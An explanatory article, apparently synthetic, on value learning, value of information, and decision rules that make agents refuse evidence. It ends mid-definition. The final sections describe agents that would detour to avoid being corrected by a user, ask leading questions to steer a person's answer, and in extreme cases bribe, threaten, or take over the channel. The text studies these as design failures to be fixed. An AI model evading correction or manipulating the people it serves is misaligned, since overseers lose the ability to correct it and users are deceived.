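# Learning what people want by observing them: the value of information against the risk of catastrophic error

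## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about the utility function?

In value learning, an artificial agent works out what people want from evidence, such as their choices and their answers to questions, instead of starting with a fixed goal written by a designer. Designers often write down a goal that stops describing what they want once a machine pursues it competently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The policy that earns the most reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again repeatedly. A better optimiser would not help, because the robot is already doing well by the goal it has. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, expects such errors to become more harmful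 as systems improve, because people will use capable systems where more is at stake and those systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

A value learner assigns probabilities to many candidate goals. Whether this makes it safer depends on where those probabilities come from and how it uses them to make decisions.

### Utility, prior and posterior

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's *expected utility*. A rational agent in this literature picks the action with the highest expected utility. Work on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, usually uses a *reward function*, which scores each step, but the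 difference matters little here.

People make choices that contradict one another, so it is an open question whether they have utility functions at all. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post on learning human values in full, the post's author suggests ranking every course of action, taking the best, and using any utility function for which that course is optimal. Another participant replied that this depends entirely on what "best" means, which he did not know how to define. The mathematics of value learning assumes that a utility function exists, and the objection remains unresolved.

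Consider a delivery robot with one parcel. The robot is 60% sure that the user wants it at home and 40% sure that the user wants it at the office. The right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0. (The example has a forerunner in *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about a drone that must bring somebody a sandwich without knowing whether he is at home or at work.)

| Action | Utility if the user wants it at home (60%) | Utility if the user wants it at the office (40%) | Expected utility |
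| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver to home | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deliver to office | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The figures 60% and 40% are the robot's *prior*, its probabilities over the candidate utility functions before it sees any evidence. Suppose the robot then finds a form that the same user filled in for a similar parcel last week. The form had two boxes, and the user ticked "office". To learn from this choice, the robot needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with a given utility function would behave. Statisticians call this the likelihood.

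*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a standard model of how people choose. The probability that a person picks an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is how good the action is by that person's own utility function and α is the robot's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the person picks at random. As α grows, mistakes become rarer, especially bad ones. Researchers call such a person *noisily rational*. If the right box is worth 1 to a user and the wrong box is worth 0, then with α at about 1.39 the user ticks the right box 80% of the time.

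Bayes' rule then says to multiply each prior probability by the probability of the observed choice, and to rescale so that the results sum to 1:

- office: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- home: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- probability of office after the observation: 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

These new probabilities, 73% for the office and 27% for home, are the *posterior*. The robot now drives to the office. If it had assumed that the user ticks boxes at random, the same form would have left the probabilities at 60% and 40%, and the robot would have gone to the house. The parcel's destination therefore depended on both the form and the robot's assumption about how people fill in forms.

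### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work led to the idea of an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. One began with speculation about machines far more intelligent than people. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argued that a reinforcement learner's only goal is to maximise its expected reward, which does not match human goals, so a very capable one would often act against human goals. It proposed replacing the fixed reward with "a pool of possible utility functions" (quoted in the overview of value learning on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety and rationality), each with a probability that depends on everything the agent has done and observed so far.

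To choose an action, Dewey's agent considers each complete history *h* that might follow. It weighs the history by its probability given the action, and scores it with the utility functions that would then look likely:

value of action *a* = Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) × Σ_U P(U | *h*) × U(*h*)

The important term is P(U | *h*), which makes the agent judge a future by the beliefs about utility that the evidence in that future would support, rather than by the beliefs it holds now. Dewey argued that such an agent can learn any unknown utility function so long as its designers give it "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about that function. In the delivery example, this is the rule about the boxes. His formula requires such a rule but doesn't specify it, so the designers have to supply one.

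The other line came from machine learning and had more modest aims. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a function that gives zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. To choose among the candidates, they used rules of thumb that favour reward functions under which the observed behaviour does much better than the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir instead kept the whole posterior, reasoning that the evidence is usually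 too limited to single out one function. This posterior is much the same object as Dewey's weighted pool, and they also supplied a worked-out human model and an algorithm for sampling from the posterior.

Inferring a person's reward function doesn't settle what a robot should do with it. A robot that learns by observation that people want coffee in the morning should not come to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore gave the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, but left it uncertain what that reward is. In their *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences. Both know the prior over θ, but only the human knows its actual value. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the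 human a reason to teach, although the payoff doesn't explicitly reward either. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but a person in an assistance game may give up a little reward now to make her preferences clearer.

### When nothing more can be learned

Uncertainty about its goal does not by itself make an agent cautious. Suppose the delivery robot has the same beliefs it had before it found the form, but no form exists, nobody answers the phone, and it must choose now. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for driving to the house and 0.4 for driving to the office. A second robot with no uncertainty, whose fixed utility function assigns 0.6 to a parcel at home and 0.4 to a parcel at the office, would behave identically because its expected utilities are the same as the first robot's.

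The general argument takes one step. An uncertain agent averages over outcomes and then over utility functions. Both are sums, so it may as well average over the utility functions first, which leaves a single function:

Σ_U P(U) × Σ_o P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) = Σ_o P(*o* | *a*) × [ Σ_U P(U) × U(*o*) ]

The bracket on the right is the *average utility function*. Ramachandran and Amir prove the same result for agents that act over many steps. For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states, so the policy with the best expected result is the best policy for the mean reward function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this equivalence well known and states that it depends on the agent being unable to learn anything further about its reward.

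In an example from the assistance-game paper, a human wants paperclips and staples, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips. She makes two items, and then the robot acts once, making either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely, so the mean is 1/2. If it had to act on this alone, it would make 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50, because 90 of either kind would give only 45. Now suppose it first sees her make two staples, and its model of her predicts that she does this when θ is below 1/3. The posterior is then uniform from 0 to 1/3, with mean 1/6. The robot acts as though θ were exactly 1/6 and makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75 (calculated from the paper's payoffs). A robot certain that θ = 1/2 would also have made 50 of each in the first case, so that choice is not evidence of prudence.

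Averaging takes into account how much is at stake. If the user who wants the parcel at the office would suffer a loss of 100 from a delivery to the house, the house scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4, so the robot doesn't deliver there. A robot with that number written into a fixed utility function would make the same choice. Averaging alone gives the robot no reason to wait, ask, or keep both addresses available, because none of these helps unless information arrives later. Averaging also requires the candidate utility functions to share a scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the choices of a fully rational person who has it, but it multiplies that function's effect on the average by ten, so an error in scale does the same harm as an error in probability.

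The equivalence no longer holds in this simple form once the agent expects evidence, because its plan can then depend on what it learns. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies situations between the two cases, in which an agent acts under uncertainty until it learns the true reward function at some unknown time. The best policy balances average reward before that time against the ability to do well afterwards, whichever function is the true one. As the expected wait grows towards infinity, the agent can do no better than maximise the average. Any caution in its behaviour therefore comes from the prospect of correction, and decreases as the expected wait grows.

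### What can be misspecified

*Misspecification* is an error in something the designers gave the agent that makes it learn or pursue the wrong thing. A value learner can have such an error in three places, and all three errors are possible in the delivery robot.

The designers fix the robot's utility function to reward delivery to the office, but this user wants her parcels at home, so every trip is worth 0 to her. Forms and complaints won't change the robot's behavior, because it isn't designed to treat them as evidence about the goal. The vacuum robot has the same fault, which value learning is meant to correct.

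The robot's prior gives a 60% probability that the user wants home delivery, but only 20% of users like this one do. If the robot delivers there without gathering evidence, it will be right on one trip in five while expecting to be right on three. Good evidence can correct this error, but not a prior that excludes the true utility function. If the user wants the parcel left with a neighbour and no function in the pool represents that preference, the robot can't learn it, because multiplying a prior probability of zero by any likelihood gives zero.

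Observing people can leave the robot worse off if its model of how they behave is wrong. Suppose the form came with "office" already ticked and users never change it. The tick then gives no information about what anybody wants, and the probability of home should stay at 60%. But the robot believes that users tick the right box 80% of the time, so it raises its probability for the office to 73% and drives there. Its true expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so it would have done better not to look at the form. A second form like this would raise its probability for the office to 91%.

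The robot cannot in general repair its human model by watching for longer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A user who ticks "office" may want the office and choose well, or want home and reliably choose badly, and the robot sees the same ticks in both cases. Designers therefore have to assume something about which human acts are trustworthy, and reasonable assumptions can fail. One proposal in the discussion of ambitious value learning was to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go, even if everything else they do might be a mistake. The participant who proposed this conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. Deliberate communication does not remove the problem either.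 Hadfield-Menell studied people who use their actions purely as signals to a robot, and found that such codes can work as well as any strategy could, but that results become arbitrarily bad when the robot's rule for decoding the signals differs from the person's. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses a mismatch of this kind, between people who simply do a task and people who do it to teach.

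An agent that learns what people want can recover from a wrong first guess, unlike an agent with a fixed utility function. But its recovery depends on its prior and its human model, which its designers had to write down in advance, much as they would otherwise have written down the goal. If these are sound, the agent can calculate the value of observing before it acts, but if they are not, observing can leave it more confident in the wrong goal than it was at the start. The question is when the value of observing outweighs that risk, especially where a wrong action can't be undone.

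## How much is it worth to learn more about what people want?

Suppose the delivery robot is again 60% sure that its user wants the parcel at home and 40% sure that she wants it at the office, but can phone her before it sets off. She always answers correctly, so if the robot calls, it drives to the right place and gets a reward of 1. Without the call, it drives to her home and its expected reward is 0.6. The call is therefore worth 0.4, which is the most reward the robot should give up to make it.

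The *value of information* is the utility an agent expects if it can choose after seeing a piece of evidence, minus the utility it expects if it must choose now.

value of information = Σ_e P(*e*) × max_a E[U(*a*) | *e*] − max_a E[U(*a*)]

Here *e* ranges over everything the agent might observe, *a* ranges over the actions it can take, and E[U(*a*) | *e*] is the expected utility of *a* under the agent's posterior after seeing *e*.

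Real users make mistakes. Suppose the user names the right address with probability *r*, whichever address she wants. When the robot hears "office", either she wants the office and spoke correctly, which has probability 0.4*r*, or she wants home and misspoke, which has probability 0.6(1 − *r*). Driving to the office is the better choice only if 0.4*r* is larger than 0.6(1 − *r*), which means *r* must be above 0.6. In that case the robot follows whatever answer it gets, arrives at the right place with probability *r*, and gains *r* − 0.6 from the call. An answer that is right 80% of the time, like the tick on last week's form, is worth 0.2. If *r* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the call is worth nothing, because the robot would drive to the house whatever the user said. Below 0.4 her answers would become useful again, since the robot could do the opposite. A real call also takes time, and the robot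 would subtract the value of that time from these figures.

### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that they can't be, so long as the information is free and the agent maximises expected utility. The proof is short. Let *a*\* be the action that looks best now. The agent could look at the evidence, ignore it, and take *a*\* anyway. On average this gives exactly what *a*\* gives without looking, because the posteriors average out to the prior:

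Σ_e P(*e*) × E[U(*a*\*) | *e*] = E[U(*a*\*)]

If the agent uses the evidence, it takes the action that is best given each *e*, which is at least as good as *a*\* given *e*. Each term on the left, and so the sum, either stays the same or grows. The gain is above zero exactly when some possible observation would make another action strictly better than *a*\*.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, express the idea by comparing the average of the maximums with the maximum of the averages. In their example, one urn holds ten black marbles and another holds ten white ones. A coin toss selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so betting now is worth 1 on average. A person who first learns which urn the coin selected bets only if it is the black one, and can expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

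In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives a geometric version, plotting the expected utility of the best available action against the agent's probability. For the delivery robot the graph is a V, since with probability *p* for "home" its best expected utility is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Evidence moves the robot to other points on the graph. Its average expected utility after the evidence lies on the straight line between those points, and because the graph bends upwards, the line never passes below the graph. The answer that is right 80% of the time moves the robot's probability from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the line between those two points has a height of 0.8 at probability 0.6.

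Frank Ramsey had drawn much the same picture in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes another forerunner, a neglected 1931 paper. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, credits David Blackwell (1951) and Ronald Howard (1966), among others, with similar results.

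Good's result is about expected value, so a particular piece of evidence can still do harm. With answers that are right 80% of the time, the robot goes to the office whenever it hears "office". This corrects a delivery that would have gone to the wrong place in 32% of cases, and misdirects one that would have gone to the right place in 12%. The value of 0.2 is the difference between the two.

The expected gain in Good's theorem is also calculated from the agent's own beliefs. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth mentions Good's later observation that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing. A robot's designers are in that position. A robot that trusts the form with "office" already ticked calculates that looking at it is worth 0.2, although looking actually lowers its payoff. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because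 it guarantees only that the robot expects to gain.

### Uncertainty, information gain and value

It is tempting to think that the more uncertain an agent is about what people want, the more carefully it will act. A forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that uncertainty is the wrong thing to look at. A natural measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 for an agent that is sure and 1 bit for an agent torn evenly between two possibilities. But an agent that expects to learn nothing more acts on its average utility function, however high its entropy. The post suggests thinking instead about *expected information gain*, which is roughly how poorly the agent expects its present beliefs to approximate its later ones. (Formally, it is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.)

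This is an improvement, but the value of information depends on what the agent can do with it, and information gain doesn't measure that. The table compares the three quantities in variations on the delivery example.

| What the robot could find out | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The address, but nobody picks up the phone | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
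| The address, from an answer that is right 60% of the time | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| The address, from an answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| The address, from an answer that is always right | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Whether the user prefers brown or blue paper, when the parcel is already wrapped | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether delivery to the house would do serious damage | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

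The question about wrapping paper yields the most information but is worth nothing, because the robot can no longer change the paper. In the last row, the robot puts the chance that delivering to the house has a utility of 1 at 99%, and the chance that it has a utility of −50 at 1%. It can also leave the parcel at the depot, which has a utility of 0. Delivering without asking has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. With a reliable answer, the robot can choose the depot in the bad case, which raises the expected utility to 0.99. The answer is therefore worth 0.5, more than a perfect answer about the address in the original example, even though the robot had very little to learn.

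Evidence has value only if it could change what the agent does, and its value depends on how much is at stake in that change. An agent can seek such evidence without valuing learning for its own sake. A reader of the forum post asked whether a cautious agent would need a deeper utility function that rewards it for discovering its real one. Another participant replied that it wouldn't, since the agent only needs to choose as though nature had picked one utility function according to the agent's prior and would score the agent by that function. Learning which function nature picked then helps the agent score better.

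### Choosing which question to ask

*Preference elicitation* systems question a person in order to advise her or act for her, and some use the value of information to choose the questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked on prenatal testing. Two tests can detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, and both raise the risk of miscarriage. Which test a woman should have, if any, depends heavily on how she feels about each of those outcomes. Their model had 108 outcomes, far too many to ask about one by one. Clinicians had often used a single utility function for every patient instead, which led to the uniform advice that all women over 35 should have a test.

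Their program starts from a prior that it estimates from the utility functions of other women. Each question offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, a woman who prefers the certain outcome values it above *p*. The program calculates how much each possible question would improve its advice on average, asks the one that would improve it most, and updates on the answer. It stops when the expected loss from giving advice now falls below a threshold.

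In principle *p* could be any number between 0 and 1. But Chajewska and colleagues proved that when the utilities of the outcomes are independent of one another, the most valuable *p* is always one at which two strategies are equally good, so the program can skip all the others. This fits the pattern in the table, where a question is useful when different answers would lead to different decisions.

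Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. The worst loss for any one woman was 0.28, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold reduced the worst loss to 0.087 but required 5.9 to 9 questions on average. All these losses are measured against the utility functions from the earlier study. Chajewska and colleagues report that people find such questions hard and that many answer inconsistently, so a small loss means that the advice fitted the earlier answers, which may not be quite what the women wanted.

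The program looks only one question ahead, because working out the value of every possible series of questions takes too much computation. This can make it stop asking too early. Suppose the delivery robot can ask two of the user's colleagues, each of whom is independently right 60% of the time. One answer alone is worth nothing. But if both colleagues say "office", the office becomes the more likely address, at 60%, and the robot should go there. The pair of answers is worth about 0.05, but a robot that values them one at a time will never ask for either.

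*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example where the loss is larger. Six outcomes form a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each, but the system doesn't know which pair she likes. It can choose a safe decision worth about 0.75 or one of six risky decisions, each of which leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. If it knew the pair, it could expect 0.95. Suppose it asks about one outcome. If the user likes it, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth 0.725, the average of 0.95 for picking the right pair and 0.5 for picking the wrong one. If she doesn't like it, four pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth 0.5. The safe decision is better in both cases, so no single question has any value, and a system that looks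 only one question ahead takes the safe decision without asking anything. But two or three well-chosen questions, reliably answered, would identify the pair and raise the expected utility by 0.2. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so asking them would reduce that gain by at most 0.06.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies to a series of answers as well as to a single one, but it shows that the values of separate questions don't simply add up. To handle this, Boutilier planned the entire conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model for an agent that can't directly see the state of the world it acts in. The hidden state is the user's utility function. At each step the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or makes its final decision. An exact solution is infeasible, so Boutilier approximated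 the long-run value of each question in advance. In his preliminary experiments the system generally asked few questions, but it frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximations were too loose. Looking further ahead is better in theory, but it takes more computation, which leaves more room for error.

### When a rational agent refuses free information

Good's proof has several conditions, and each of them can fail.

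Information is free in Good's sense only if getting it doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until it's needed. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Asking people what they want can similarly change their preferences. In the off-switch paper, Neth points out that a robot's proposal might change what the person wants, so that the person reports a preference the proposal helped to create.

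The value of information also depends on how the agent evaluates its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone. The player may also take a transparent box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act partly by what it is a sign of, takes only the closed box. If the predictor offers him a free look inside before he chooses, and her predictions remain just as accurate, Skyrms argues that he will refuse. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Good's theorem fails because this player treats his own act as evidence about a state of the world that the act can't affect.

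Skyrms also noticed that the agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason not to run the experiment.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that a much milder doubt is enough. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She can decline, for 0. She can make a modest bet on either side, which wins 1 or loses 1, or a reckless bet, which wins 2 or loses 10. Heads and tails look equally likely to her, so no bet is better than declining. Somebody now offers to show her the first toss before she decides. Suppose it lands heads. By her present standards, heads on the second toss would then have a probability of 2/3, which gives these values:

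- modest bet on heads: 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- reckless bet on heads: 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −2

The same holds for tails. If Ann is sure to update correctly, looking is worth 1/3. But she gives some probability ε to overreacting, so that she becomes 90% confident that the second toss will match the first and makes the reckless bet. (At exactly 90% the two bets tie at 0.8, so the example strictly needs a figure slightly above that.) Her expected utility from looking is then

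(1 − ε) × 1/3 − ε × 2

which is below zero when ε is more than 1/7, or about 14%. At ε = 0.2, looking at the coin costs her 0.13 in expectation. She should refuse, even though the information is free, true and relevant to her bet. Ann never has to make the mistake for this to hold. It is enough that she thinks she might, as people do who avoid checking their investments every day for fear of reacting to small movements.

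Neth thinks that artificial agents will have such doubts as well. Updating exactly by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable for large problems, and a physical machine can malfunction. If an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it should refuse free information. Suppose that chance is ε, and the agent expects a gain *g* from updating correctly and a loss *l* from updating wrongly. It should refuse when ε*l* is greater than (1 − ε)*g*. If ε is 1%, the loss has to be more than 99 times the gain. Few deliveries risk a loss that large relative to the gain, but a decision that could end in catastrophe may.

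Other agents refuse because they give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, an agent starts from the worst outcome of an action and adds each possible improvement. It multiplies an improvement by a function of the probability of getting at least that much, instead of by the probability itself. A cautious agent might use the square, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply this to a lottery with 100 tickets, for an agent who values money in proportion to its amount. She already holds a ticket but doesn't know its number, and chooses between two prize schemes. The safe scheme pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Its risk-weighted value is

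0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

so she prefers the safe scheme, at 1,000. Now somebody offers to tell her whether her number is between 1 and 11. If it is, the risky scheme becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both schemes pay the same. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the risky scheme, which she ranks lower, and she would rather not know. An agent that maximised expected utility would have chosen the risky scheme from the start, at 1,090, and would have had no reason to avoid the news.

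Buchak's explanation, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that evidence can mislead, and the possible gains don't always make up for this risk. The holder of ticket 1 would have had $1,000 if nobody had told her anything, but she ends up with nothing. Expected utility weighs such cases against the others by their probabilities, as it did for the 12% of parcels that went astray because of a mistaken answer. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reach a different conclusion. The ticket holder could avoid the problem by fixing a plan before she looks and keeping to it, but then the information would make no difference to her choice.

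The agent may also lack exact probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) showed that an agent whose beliefs are a set of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern's *When Ignorance is Bliss* reached a similar conclusion. Bradley and Steele show how this happens with a variant of their urn example. The two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that ranks actions by their lowest expected utility will then decline the bet and get 0. Because it foresees this, it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

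A designer who fears catastrophe might well build an agent that weighs worst cases heavily, but such agents are among those that may refuse free evidence about what people want, so Good's guarantee no longer holds. Some still ask questions. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose questions to reduce the largest loss the user could suffer from the system's decision. Bradley and Steele defend a rule for imprecise beliefs that allows an agent to refuse free evidence but never requires it to.

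An obvious reply is to keep to expected utility and exact probabilities. When a referee suggested this, Neth called it reasonable but answered that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that act for them to be so too. Keeping to expected utility seems to sacrifice less than that answer suggests, because a designer can express a great deal of caution through the utilities. If a disaster has a value of −100 or −10,000, an agent that maximises expected utility will go far out of its way to avoid it and still welcome free evidence. The designer does give up the kind of caution that no assignment of utilities can reproduce, such as that of the lottery player who rejects the risky scheme although money is worth the same to her at every amount. The reply also assumes that designers can pick the decision rule, but Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the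 architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to one. And it doesn't help Ann, who already maximises expected utility and still does better not to look at the coin.

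## Which objectives make an agent seek this information, and which make it avoid or distort it?

Good's theorem applies to an agent that scores each later choice by what it will know when it makes that choice. Designers can easily build a value learner that scores its later choices differently. Such an agent may accept a loss to stay ignorant, however uncertain it is about what people want.

### A detour to avoid the user

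The delivery robot with its 60/40 beliefs comes from a note on Arbital, an online collection of explanatory articles. The author is probably Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who mentions having written such a post in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, then takes the action that maximises that function. It assigns 60% probability to the user wanting the parcel at home, so it picks that explanation.

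One route to her house passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch. If she sees the robot heading for the house but wants the parcel at the office, she will say so, and the robot will believe her. A robot that foresees this will avoid the restaurant. Its present reward function assigns 1 to a delivery to the house and 0 to a delivery to the office. The detour guarantees a delivery to the house, while passing the restaurant carries a 40% chance that she redirects the robot to the office. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.4 to avoid her, the same amount that a reliable answer from her is worth.

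A robot that acts on its single best guess ignores its own uncertainty, and this can lead it to avoid the user. A robot that acts on its average utility function, with the house at 0.6 and the office at 0.4, has a milder form of the same fault. It expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it meets the user and 0.6 if it avoids her. The table gives the result for each way of scoring, calculated from the note's probabilities.

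| What the robot uses to score a delivery | Past the restaurant | Detour | What the robot would give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its best guess now | 0.6 | 1 | up to 0.4 to avoid the user |
| Its average utility function now | 0.52 | 0.6 | up to 0.08 to avoid the user |
| Its posterior after all the evidence is in | 1 | 0.6 | up to 0.4 to meet the user |

Armstrong (2015) calls this mistake the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after a comedy sketch, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An agent is evenly split on whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which it should value. If it scores the results by its present values, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. If it scores them by the values it would hold after the answer, asking is worth 2, so it asks. Armstrong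 warns that the error is obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing, because the two formulas differ in a single term.

Some simple fixes don't help. A robot that ignores what the user says will continue to the house even if she objects, and it will still take the detour if she might switch it off. A robot that doesn't foresee that its values may change can end up going in circles, and it still has no reason to look for her.

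### Two repairs

One repair, in the last row of the table, is to give the robot Dewey's rule as a permanent utility function, so that it scores outcomes by its final posterior over what the user wants. The robot then treats the user's wants as a fact about the world and values evidence about them just as it values evidence about traffic. The posterior must include future observations, because with past observations alone the rule reduces to the one that caused the detour.

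This repair requires a joint probability distribution over everything the robot might see and everything the user might want. A real robot usually can't compute the resulting posterior, and averaging over what the user might want again raises the problem of putting different possible preferences on a common scale.

The other repair is for the robot to learn what people want of the process itself. If asked whether the robot should dodge her so that she can't correct it, the user would obviously say no. The robot can learn this the same way it learns where she wants her parcels. The Arbital note points out that the robot then learns something closer to a set of robust instructions than to her values, since she has no fundamental interest in its procedures. An agent that imitates its user, or does what she would approve of, works this way, and it weighs the value of information only because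 she would want it to.

The note describes this approach as less principled but much easier to adapt to a machine with limited memory and approximate inference. However, it protects the user only where she has opinions about the process. She will object to a detour around a restaurant, but she may have no view on which of her colleagues the robot asks or how it words the question, and a robot can do a lot of steering through such choices.

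### Steering the answer

Suppose the robot does score deliveries by its final posterior, but its designers have defined the right address as whatever the user says when asked. Armstrong adds in the comments on his 2016 post that the drive to the office takes more energy. If the extra energy reduces the reward by 0.3, a neutral question gives the robot an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" gives it a reward of 1. The robot would give up as much as 0.12 in reward to ask the leading question, and would count the result as a success.

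Now suppose the robot treats her wish as a fact that she already knows and reports in her answer. A leading question that always gets the same answer then gives the robot no information. The robot would drive to the house as before and expect 0.6, so the neutral question is better by 0.28.

An agent with a good model of people has many ways to steer them. In his 2015 paper, Armstrong mentions asking selected people, picking a moment when they are tired, and using ambiguous words. In extreme cases the agent could bribe or threaten somebody, or take over the channel and send itself the answers. To rule out the motive for all this, he proposes a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function U and every action *a*,

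E[ P(U is correct) after *a* ] = P(U is correct) now

The neutral question meets this condition because the probability of "home" moves to 1 or 0 but still averages 0.6. The leading question violates it by always moving the probability to 1. This can't happen to an ordinary Bayesian, which would already believe "home" if it knew the answer would convince it.

The condition is too weak. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make three of one item and only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it doesn't ask which item is right, it will make three of the easy item, which has a one-half chance of being right, so it expects a utility of 1.5. But it knows that if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard item is right. It would then make one of that item, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right whatever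 the agent does, so the agent satisfies the condition and still avoids learning. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as "cake is easy". He says he doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this stricter condition, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

He also offers a rougher solution, which compensates the agent for each change of goal. When its goal changes from *u* to *v*, the designers subtract what it expects to get under *v* and add what it would have expected under *u*. It then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. A delivery robot built like this wouldn't take the detour, but it wouldn't go out of its way to meet the user either. Designers can add a preference for learning, but then the agent is no longer indifferent to the change. A compensated agent will also sacrifice anything it may value later for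 a tiny gain under its present goal.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into general definitions. A learning process is a rule that gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*) once the agent has lived through a complete history *h*. The process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent learns on average is the same whatever policy π it follows:

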